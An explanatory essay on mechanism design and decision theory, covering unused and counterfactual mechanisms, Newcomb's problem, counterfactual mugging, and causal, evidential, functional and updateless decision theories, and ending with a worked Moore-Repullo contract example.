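# Mechanism design and counterfactual reasoning in decision theory

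## What a mechanism is, and how one that never runs can matter

Mechanism design is the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Auctions, elections, arbitration procedures and traffic lights are all mechanisms in this sense. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing with no light at the same moment, one from the north and one from the east. Each would like to go first, but neither wants a crash or a long wait in which both hold back. Each reasons that a light here, changing every minute, would show green to the north–south road in even minutes. Both dashboard clocks read 8:14, so the driver from the north goes and the driver from the east stops, as they would if the light existed.

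An ordinary mechanism affects people by running, as when an auctioneer takes bids and hands over the goods. This crossing has no light, so a light could matter to the drivers only through what each thinks would have happened if there were one, and what each expects the other to do about it. Fines raise a milder version of the same puzzle, because a fine can keep people honest for years without anyone paying it. Decision theory is the study of how to choose well, and decision theories differ on what a rational agent should make of things that would have happened but did not.

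### Games, mechanisms and private information

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a game in the standard way, as a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's strategy is a choice of action or a lottery over actions. In a game with several stages, the strategy becomes a policy, a plan for what to do in every situation that might arise.

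A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Formally, a combination is an equilibrium if, for every player, u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every alternative strategy s′, where u(s, t) is what that player gets by playing s while the others play t.

This test involves a counterfactual because it depends on what a player would get by doing something she does not in fact do. It also assumes that the others would carry on as before. *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (2016) likens this assumption to holding temperature and pressure fixed when applying Avogadro's law to a gas. Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) drops the assumption by allowing a player to believe that the others would act differently if she switched strategy. Its logic has separate symbols for what she believes and for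 what she would still believe if she switched.

In 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the definition of a mechanism from which the modern theory grew. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, Hurwicz's mechanism was a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The messages may be bids, votes or declarations. More loosely, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices or reports into an outcome, designed so that self-interested play leads to the one the designer wants.

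Messages matter because each party has private information, such as how much she would pay for something, that the others can neither observe nor deduce. Economists call this information her type. A village can ask each household what a bridge is worth to it. If households expect to pay in proportion to their answers, they have a reason to understate the value, and a good mechanism removes that reason.

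The usual example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán checks it case by case. Say a bidder values a lamp at $10 and the best rival bid is $7. If she bids $10, she wins the lamp for $7, a gain of $3. Bidding $12 changes nothing, and bidding $5 loses the lamp. If she values it at $5 instead, an honest bid loses and costs her nothing, while a bid of $8 wins at $7 and leaves her $2 worse off. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can't do better than bidding her true value.

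The designer wants the lamp to go to whoever values it most. A rule like this, which maps the participants' types or preferences to an outcome, is called a social choice function. It is distinct from the mechanism, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that voting rules, in the formal theory, are mappings from inputs to decisions, and that different sets of instructions could produce the same mapping. Similarly, first-price and second-price auctions can be different mechanisms for the same social choice function. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and the seller holds a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. The bidder with the higher value still wins, and the seller still takes in about $33 on average,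 as in the second-price auction.

A *direct* mechanism is one in which people report their types, and it is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is an equilibrium. The revelation principle holds that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can produce any outcome that people reach in an equilibrium of another mechanism. Suppose a person of type t sends the message m(t) in equilibrium. Now suppose a clerk asks for her type and sends the corresponding message for her. Reporting a false type t′ would get her what sending m(t′) would have got her before, and she already preferred m(t).

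In the first-price auction, the clerk asks each bidder for her value and bids half of it for her. Economists use the revelation principle to save work, since it lets them search for the best mechanism among direct ones only. Nobody holds the original auction. The clerk works out how it would have gone and acts on the result, much as the drivers did with their light. But the clerk still needs the bidders' reports, because their values can't be calculated.

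The revelation principle guarantees that truth-telling is *an* equilibrium, but a mechanism may have others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives elections as an example. If voters all believe that a candidate has no chance, a vote for her looks wasted, so she loses because they expected her to. Someone who imagines an election may therefore know its rules and everyone's preferences and still be unable to say who would have won.

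### The Prisoners' Dilemma and Chicken

Two small games illustrate most of the difficulties. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, Alice and Bob each stand in front of a machine and may put in $100. If Alice does, $200 comes out of Bob's machine, and if Bob does, $200 comes out of Alice's. They choose at the same time. The table lists their results in dollars, Alice's first.

| | Bob pays in | Bob keeps his money |
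|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays in** | 100, 100 | −100, 200 |
| **Alice keeps her money** | 200, −100 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call paying in "cooperating" and keeping the money "defecting". Alice ends up $100 richer by defecting, whatever Bob does. If he cooperates, she gains $200 instead of $100, and if he defects, she gains nothing instead of losing $100. Bob is in the same position. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and gain nothing, although both would prefer the outcome in which they cooperate and gain $100 each.

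In Chicken the players have to settle who gives way.

| | Bob goes straight | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes straight** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Strictly speaking, these are the payoffs of the Battle of the Sexes, another textbook game, with the labels on one player's actions swapped. In that game, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. In Chicken itself, two drivers do fairly well if both swerve. Garrido-Merchán gives them 6 each in that case. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other driver gets 7, and both get 0 if they crash. With the simpler payoffs above, the players only have to settle who goes first.

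Either outcome in which exactly one player swerves is a Nash equilibrium, but Alice and Bob disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each goes straight with probability 2/3. They then fail to coordinate five times in nine, and each earns 2/3 on average, which is less than the player who gives way earns in either of the first two equilibria. A traffic light that gives each of them priority half the time would raise both averages to 1.5.

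The light needs no police either, because a player who sees red and expects the other to go gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving on. This is why an imaginary light was enough for the drivers at the crossing. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a signal for both players to pay in would not work, because each would gain $100 by ignoring it whether or not the other obeyed. To get both to pay in, something has to make what one player does depend on what the other does.

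### Counterfactual dependence and causing

B depends counterfactually on A if B would have been different had A been different. The best-known account of when such claims are true is David Lewis's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes. Lewis ranks all the ways the world might have been by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. In other words, having A with C takes a smaller departure from the facts than having A without C. Lewis also counts the claim as trivially true if A is impossible.

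Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea, but an event can cause another that does not depend on it. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her fire, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, but the death did not depend on her, since the second would have fired if she had not. Lewis handled the case by tracing a chain of dependence. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already held back.

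Dependence without causation is just as easy to find. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing the two letters was part of writing the name, not a cause of it. Cases with a common cause are more troublesome. A barometer falls and a storm follows, both because the air pressure dropped. The storm seems to depend on the barometer if we reason that, had the barometer not fallen, the pressure would not have dropped, and so there would have been no storm. Lewis called the first step of such reasoning "backtracking" and excluded it from the test for causation. His standard reading holds the past fixed until about the moment of the supposed change, so the pressure still drops and the storm still arrives. Decision theories disagree about whether someone deciding what to do should also refuse to backtrack.

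If nobody incurs a fine, it is never collected, so its collection causes nothing. The law behind it does exist, and people's belief in that law helps cause them to comply. Their behaviour still depends on what would have followed a breach, in the sense that they would have acted otherwise had a breach carried no penalty. An imaginary traffic light has no law behind it, so only the drivers' own reasoning can cause their behaviour.

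### Unused mechanisms, unplayed games and counterfactual mechanisms

An **unused mechanism** would run if someone deviated, but nobody does. For example, suppose a referee in the Prisoners' Dilemma fines anyone who keeps their money $150. If the other player pays in, a player now gains $50 by keeping their money and $100 by paying in. If the other player keeps their money, a player loses $150 by doing the same and $100 by paying in. Paying in is better in both cases, so both players do it and the referee never collects a fine. Game theorists say that the fine is off the equilibrium path, meaning that it does not occur when everyone plays the equilibrium, even though players pay in because they expect to be fined otherwise.

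This works only if the players believe that the referee would notice a breach and collect the fine, even if collecting it were inconvenient, and if the fine exceeds the $100 gained by defecting. *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer StrivingForLegibility, applies the same idea to war, where a visible readiness to fight may keep the fighting "purely counterfactual". Accurate beliefs matter more in war, because a side that misjudges the other's readiness can set off the conflict.

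An **unplayed game** is one that the same agents could have faced had chance gone otherwise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice and Bob play the Prisoners' Dilemma or divide $1,000, with Alice proposing the split and Bob accepting or refusing it. The toss results in the division. Alice offers Bob $500 if she concludes that he would have cooperated in the Prisoners' Dilemma, and $300 if she concludes that he would have defected. The Prisoners' Dilemma went unplayed only because of the coin toss, with no rule broken and no referee standing by.

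This can influence Bob only if Alice can tell, with some accuracy, what he would have done, and he expects her to act on it. The sum to be divided must also be large enough to outweigh what he could gain by defecting. The hardest condition to meet is that Bob must choose by judging a whole policy, covering both results of the toss, or have bound himself to one beforehand. Otherwise Alice's policy gives him no reason to pay in, because if the coin had landed the other way, he would have known at the machine that there was no $1,000 to divide and that keeping his money would leave him $100 better off for certain.

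A **counterfactual mechanism** is one that no one builds or runs, but whose outcome agents work out by reasoning and then act on. The light at the crossing is a simple case. *To Boldly Code*, a companion piece to StrivingForLegibility's essay, gives a more elaborate one, in which two computer programs about to play a game each have a copy of the other's code. Without exchanging any messages, each simulates a negotiation between them over how to play, checks that the other will keep its side of the simulated bargain, and then plays accordingly. People may do something similar without code. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes "virtual bargaining", which means simulating how everyone affected by a decision would bargain over it.

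Here nothing would punish a breach, so compliance depends entirely on the agents' reasoning. Each must be able to work out what the mechanism would have produced, and must expect the others to work it out and act on it too. Each must also prefer the result to the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they reach no agreement. Where an agent would gain by disobeying, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma, each also needs some assurance that the other will do his part only if she does hers. The drivers could work out the result easily because a clock gave them a public fact to reason from. Bidders in an imagined auction would need to know one another's valuations, which aren't public. The parties also have to imagine the same mechanism. If one driver pictures a light and the other a rule of giving way to the right, both may conclude that they have priority.

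## How decision theories judge what would happen

Decision theorists usually describe a rational choice as a calculation of expected utility. The agent lists the outcomes that might follow and gives each a number for how much she values it. She weights each number by how likely the outcome would be if she took a given action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the sum as

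EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of outcome o, x is whatever the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would follow if she did a. The formula doesn't specify how to determine that probability, so two people who want the same things and know the same facts can still choose differently if they interpret ↪ differently.

An evidential decision theorist reads the arrow as ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a, x). She asks how likely o is if she learns that she does a.

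A causal decision theorist uses P(o | do(a), x) instead. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that she sets her action to a, works out its effects, and leaves everything else as it was. She does not reason back from her choice to its causes, just as Lewis did not reason back from the falling barometer to its cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory as a third reading. In this theory, a decision is the output of a procedure F, which takes what the agent has seen, x, and returns her action, a. Somebody else may have a copy or an accurate model of F, so the agent supposes that F returns a and adjusts everything that depends on that output, including other people's forecasts of her choice. Her probability for an outcome o is P(o | do(F(x) = a)).

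### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known test case in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in B if the forecast was that she would take only B, left B empty otherwise, and then went away.

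An evidential reasoner takes only B. If she does, B is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, B is full with probability 0.01, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A causal reasoner takes both boxes. Nothing she does now can change what is in B, so she uses the same probability p that B is full in both calculations. Taking B alone is worth $1,000,000p. Taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is better whatever p is. The predictor usually foresees this reasoning, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

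A functional reasoner calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential reasoner, $990,000 and $11,000, and also takes only B, but for a different reason. She holds that the forecast depends on what her decision procedure returns, much as two calculators working on the same sum show the same answer.

Causal decision theorists accept that people who follow their theory end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. They usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that someone standing at the boxes can do nothing about it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays people for the boxes they take, whatever their reasons.

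A blackmail case separates evidential from functional reasoning. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or if it has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. An evidential reasoner pays because, given the letter, paying means that the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that it has termites and she loses $1,000,000.

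Her payment doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is q, people who refuse such letters lose $1,000,000q on average, and people who pay lose an additional $1,000(1 − q). Causal and functional reasoners both refuse. The functional reasoner thinks her procedure affects whether a letter comes, but not whether the house has termites.

Causal reasoners also face an embarrassing case. Suppose Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. She values escape at $1,000,000, and someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that would give her an even chance of it. A causal reasoner declines the coin because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, and so calculates that one of the cities already gives her at least an even chance.

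### From acts to policies

In all these cases the agent chooses an act. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a game in which what she would do in a situation that may never arise matters more than the act she chooses. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She has never heard of the game before and will never play it again.

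Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of keeping the money is worth nothing. After the toss, x includes the fact that the coin fell tails, so paying is worth −$100 and keeping the money is worth $0 on both the causal and the evidential reading. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, where Nesov posted the puzzle, points out that both kinds of reasoner refuse Omega, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

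An updateless agent avoids this conflict by ranking policies before she takes account of what she has seen. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, introduced the idea by treating the agent as a program S with an input X. The program has to settle what would follow, wherever anyone runs or models S on X, from its returning one output instead of another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version with two steps. The agent first works out, for every policy f,

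EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if she follows f. She picks the best policy, f\*. Then she looks at her input and does what f\* prescribes for it.

In Nesov's game, the agent only has to choose what to do if the coin lands tails. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so an agent following the optimal policy f\* pays when the coin lands tails. If Omega's forecasts are instead right with probability c, paying has an expected value of $5,000c − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000(1 − c), so paying is the better policy whenever c exceeds 50.5%.

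An updateless agent still uses information. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that an updateless agent who once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches would keep choosing them even after finding that she prefers hummus. But "take whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and it is better than "take avocado" even by her original probabilities. Updating and following the best policy lead to different choices only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens in cases where she observes something else.

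Causal reasoners can gain part of this advantage by committing in advance to how they will act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the limits of this approach. Suppose a causal reasoner can fix her future behaviour at noon. She will commit to taking one box against any predictor who studies her after noon, because the commitment will affect what that predictor finds. She will not commit to this against a predictor who studied her that morning, because nothing she does at noon can change what that predictor observed. Even after committing, she therefore remains open to blackmail from anyone who obtained a copy of her program before noon.

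### Resolute choice and constrained maximization

Philosophers had defended keeping to a plan in other ways. Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to town if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once there, she would gain nothing by paying. If she is a causal or evidential reasoner and knows herself well, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her behind.

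In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen contrasted two ways of handling such a problem. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't pay, so she rules out the plan "promise and pay". A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because she has adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes. In this case, she promises to pay and does so after she reaches town.

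David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked which disposition is worth having. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits her most, given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, and otherwise does what benefits her most. Whether her restraint benefits her depends on how well people can recognize one another's dispositions.

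Take the Prisoners' Dilemma with the two money machines, and suppose that a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. With probability q, a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, pays in and loses $100 while he gains $200. In all other meetings both keep their money. A constrained maximizer then gains 100rp − 100(1 − r)q dollars on average, and a straightforward one gains 200rq. Constraint does better if

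p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

If half the population is constrained, people must be more than three times as likely to recognise a fellow cooperator as to mistake a cheat for one.

Neither argument applies easily to Nesov's game. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan she has adopted, but the player in Nesov's game learns the rules and the result of the toss together, so she has no chance to adopt a plan beforehand. Gauthier's article *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which Soares and Fallenstein name as a forerunner of choosing by policy, adds the condition that an agent should keep to a plan only while she expects to do better by continuing than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker meets this condition, since she is $1,000 poorer but alive. A player who has seen tails does not, because without the plan she would still have her $100.

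The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that binding oneself is valuable but draws a different conclusion from it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* he argues that an agent who has bound herself to take one box makes no decision when she faces the boxes, but carries out an earlier one as an automaton would. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking just one box but could not rationally decide to do so.

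### Decision rules that others can depend on

An updateless agent needs a way to represent that other people respond to her policy as well as to her acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides one. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each event, representing whatever governs it. For a decision, this second node is the agent's decision rule.

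Newcomb's problem then has two chains that start from the same place:

decision rule → action → payoff

decision rule → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner sets the action, which cuts the arrow leading into it in the causal graph. The prediction stays the same, so she takes both boxes. If she sets the decision rule instead, the change affects both the prediction and the action. This requires no arrow pointing back in time, because the predictor studied the rule before it produced the action.

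The extra node also resolves a confusion about predictions that the agent can see. Suppose both boxes are transparent. An agent might decide to take one box if B is empty and both if it is full, which would falsify any prediction of her action. In the graph, the action and the prediction affect each other, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule. The predictor fills B only if he expects the agent to take one box *on seeing it full*.

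In this version, causal and evidential reasoners who see the million take both boxes, because they already know the contents. An agent who always takes both boxes finds B full only 1% of the time and gets $11,000 on average. An agent who takes only B when it is full, and both boxes when B is empty, gets an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

To get the second result, an agent has to choose her rule and leave what she has seen out of the calculation. If she chooses a rule while taking it as given that B is full, she will choose the rule of taking both. MacDermott and colleagues call theories "updateless" if they meet both conditions and "updateful" if they take the observation as given. Combining these two types with three readings of the arrow gives six theories.

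| Theory | What the agent compares | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Actions as evidence, given what she sees | One box | Both |
| Causal | Effects of actions, given what she sees | Both | Both |
| Updateful functional | Physical and logical effects of actions, given what she sees | One box | Both |
| Updateless evidential | Decision rules as evidence | One box | One box |
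| Updateless causal | Effects of decision rules | One box | One box |
| Functional | Physical and logical effects of decision rules | One box | One box |

"Logical effects" here are changes to everything that computes the same function, even if no signal passes between the places where it runs. The last two rows of the table agree because the predictor has studied the agent. The rows would differ if the only link between two agents were that they reason alike, as twins or copies might.

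### Supposing the impossible

If F returns "one box" for some input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 and 1,048 necessarily make 7,336. Asking what would have happened if F had returned "both" therefore means supposing something mathematically impossible. Lewis counted all claims about what would follow from an impossibility as trivially true. On his account, "if F had returned 'both', B would have been empty" and "if F had returned 'both', B would have been full" are both true, so neither helps anyone choose. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and describe this as the main drawback of their theory.

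In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that the theory's defenders can repair its account of what would happen if F gave a different answer. Mathematicians do reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. Schwarz also asks whether F would still have given the same answers to other problems if it had answered one differently. If not, an agent could choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would gain her in another.

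MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that nobody can say for certain which things compute F. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omit it wherever ours does. It may be calculating something different, or the minus sign may mean "positive" in that country, and both descriptions fit the machine. We would be similarly unsure whether a predictor is running an agent's procedure. Many predictors also don't run the agent's procedure at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, someone could predict fairly well from nationality alone, and an agent following functional decision theory would apparently have to treat that as a mere correlation and take both.

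Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason about mathematical claims without knowing whether they are true, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a given predictor would have reacted. This helps somewhat in practice, but being unsure whether a claim is true differs from supposing a claim one knows is false. Defenders also argue that causal decision theorists have to suppose impossible things, since in a deterministic world the past could not have led to any other choice. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) answers that causal theorists hold fixed only what depends causally on what, not the initial state of the universe.

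Soares and Fallenstein tried to use proofs in place of a theory of counterfactual suppositions. Their idealised agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each, it looks for a policy and a proof that, if the agent follows the policy, that outcome results. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In a blackmail case where refusing deters the blackmailer, the agent finds a proof that refusing leads to no loss, so it refuses.

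The method fails for a program that always returns "low". It can be proved that this program never returns "medium", and a false premise implies anything, including "if it returns 'medium', the best outcome results". The search may therefore pick "medium" as the best choice although "high" is better. An agent that applies the search to itself avoids this error, because if it proved that it would not follow some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and it would then follow it after all. But the method needs unlimited power to search for proofs, and it works poorly when chance is involved.

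The objection is weaker against reasoning about policies than against functional decision theory as a whole. In Nesov's game, the agent can suppose that she is the kind of person who pays. Such people exist, so she supposes nothing impossible. Schwarz himself asks why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use this kind of supposition. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory, because it requires only knowledge of how people with different decision rules fare. A decision theory needs an account of impossible suppositions when an agent reasons about someone who has never observed her and merely computes the same thing.

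### Paying after the coin has landed

Many philosophers find the updateless verdict absurd because the coin has already landed, the agent can no longer win the $10,000, and paying the $100 gains nothing. Schwarz gives the example of someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance of facing a similar demand again. An agent following functional decision theory refuses to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

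MacAskill turned the complaint into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. He illustrated it with a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100, while the left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she forecast that the agent would take the right-hand box. A functional reasoner would still take the left-hand box.

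Judged in advance, a policy of going right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of going left costs nothing but carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of death. Going left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill's agent is in the rare case where that policy turns out badly. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who replied to MacAskill in the comments, argued that a predictor's stated error rate implies a range of possible outcomes, and that a fair test counts them all.

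A functional reasoner will pay blackmail if refusing would cost her more on average. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. If blackmailers have a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting her to pay, a policy of refusing costs her $900 on average, so she refuses. If that chance is above 0.1%, paying is the cheaper policy.

In a symmetrical version of Nesov's game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 every time, while someone who always refuses gains nothing. A causal reasoner can still correctly say that, once the coin has landed, she would be $100 better off keeping her money, but she can't attribute the payer's success to luck.

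Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept. He would rather change what agents want than adopt a new theory of choice. A causal reasoner proud enough to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer also deters blackmail. MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, so that paying can be the wrong act even though it comes from the best disposition. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 essay on updateless reasoning, proposes a similar compromise. It treats "do whatever it would have been good to commit to" as a resolution that anyone can adopt, and lets causal theorists keep their use of the word "rational".

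In mechanism design, the dispute over that word matters less than whether others can expect the agent to pay. A resolution to pay works if the agent will keep it and others can tell that the agent will. Omega gives nothing on heads to an agent who secretly plans to reconsider after the coin lands.

### Which odds to use

The $4,950 figure is calculated from the probabilities of someone who knows the rules of Nesov's game but not how the coin fell. The agent is never in that position, because she learns the rules and the result at the same time. Before that, she had no particular reason to expect Omega.

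A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated the difficulty with Nomega, an imagined being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega. If p is the chance that the agent meets Nomega instead of Omega, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p. Paying is then better only if p is below about 33%. Others replied that once the agent has met Omega, she can disregard Nomega. But this means taking account of Omega's arrival while ignoring the result of the coin toss, and an updateless theorist needs a reason to update on one and not the other. Another reply is that as many conceivable beings would punish a policy as would reward it, so their effects roughly cancel out.

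Schwarz makes the same point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes this time, so people committed to one box in the original leave with $1,000 and the others leave with $1,001,000. The better commitment therefore depends on which demon one is more likely to meet.

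Yudkowsky and Soares would call the revenge unfair, because it rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. They admit they have no exact definition of fairness. A reader of Schwarz's blog answered more practically that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whether to trust them, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This empirical claim seems right for ordinary dealings, but it gives little guidance about strangers with unfamiliar aims.

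Functional decision theory can also judge a choice from too early a standpoint. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and having them will make him miserable.

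Demski answers that a well-posed problem includes a process that puts agents into it, and that this process determines the odds. That works for a lottery or a published rule. For a single unexpected offer, people may disagree about what process produced it, and therefore about the best policy, even if they are all updateless.

### What each theory can make use of

A mechanism matters under all of these theories even if it is never used. If Alice knows that a referee will fine her $150 for keeping her money, even a strict causal reasoner includes the fine, because it would be an effect of keeping the money. Evidential reasoning has a small difficulty if Alice is certain that she will pay in, because the event "I keep my money" then has probability zero and the chance of a fine given that event is undefined.

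A game that was not played matters to an agent's decision only if she is updateless, or if she bound herself or resolved on a plan before the chance event. For example, a coin toss might decide whether Bob and Alice play the Prisoners' Dilemma or divide $1,000. A policy of cooperating costs Bob $100 if they play the dilemma and raises Alice's offer by $200 if they divide the money, so before a fair toss its expected value to him is $50.

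Which decision theories give an agent reason to follow a counterfactual mechanism depends on the game. At the crossing, causal reasoning is enough, because neither driver gains by ignoring a light that the other obeys. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, Alice has a selfish reason to keep an imagined bargain only if she thinks Bob's choice varies with her own. If Bob has studied her decision rule, an updateless causal reasoner can take that into account, and an ordinary causal reasoner can do the same when choosing a program for him to read. But if Alice and Bob have only worked through the same bargain in separate rooms, neither affects the other, and only an evidential or functional reasoner has a selfish reason to keep it.

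## Penalties and arbitration that exist but are never used

Even a causal reasoner takes into account a fine she would have to pay for breaking a rule, so standard economics can explain why penalties matter even when nobody incurs them. Problems arise when the court that would collect the fine cannot tell whether anyone has broken the rule. A buyer and a seller may both see that a machine is well made, though neither could prove it to a judge. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. A contract that requires the buyer to pay more for a good machine would be useless, because the buyer would call the machine bad and the judge could not contradict him.

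A court that can't observe quality can still observe what the parties announce, so it can enforce a contract that sets prices and fines based on those announcements. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988), Moore and Repullo proved that a procedure of this kind, with at most three stages, can implement almost any rule for choosing outcomes when people care about money or some other divisible good.

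### The Moore-Repullo mechanism

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, gives the example of a good that is worth 70 to the buyer if its quality is high and 20 if it is low. The buyer and seller both know the quality and want to trade at half the good's value, so the price should be 35 for high quality and 10 for low. Their contract has three steps.

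1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller lets the announcement stand, they trade at 35 or 10 accordingly.
2. The seller may challenge the announcement instead. The buyer then pays a fine of 25 to a third party.
3. After a challenge, the buyer gets a test offer. He may buy the good for 75 if he announced "high", or for 25 if he announced "low". If he accepts, the seller receives that price and the buyer's fine. If he refuses, they don't trade, and the seller also pays a fine of 25.

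The table gives the results, the buyer's first.

| Worth to the buyer | He announces | No challenge | Challenge, offer accepted | Challenge, offer refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | "high" | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
| 70 | "low" | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | "high" | −15, 35 | −80, 100 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | "low" | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |

Backward induction starts from the last step and works towards the first. Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer says "low". If the seller challenges him, he loses the fine of 25 whatever he does next, but he can then buy the good for 25. He accepts and ends up with 20, because refusing would leave him at −25. The seller foresees this, so she challenges and collects 50 instead of 10. The buyer foresees the challenge, so he says "high" and gets 35 rather than 20.

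The seller has no reason to challenge a true announcement. If the buyer has said "high", the test offer is 75, which is more than the good is worth. He would refuse it, and she would lose 25 instead of earning 35. If the good is worth 20 and he has said "low", he would refuse to pay 25 for it, and she would lose 25 instead of earning 10. The buyer therefore tells the truth in both cases, the seller doesn't challenge him, and nobody pays a fine or receives a test offer.

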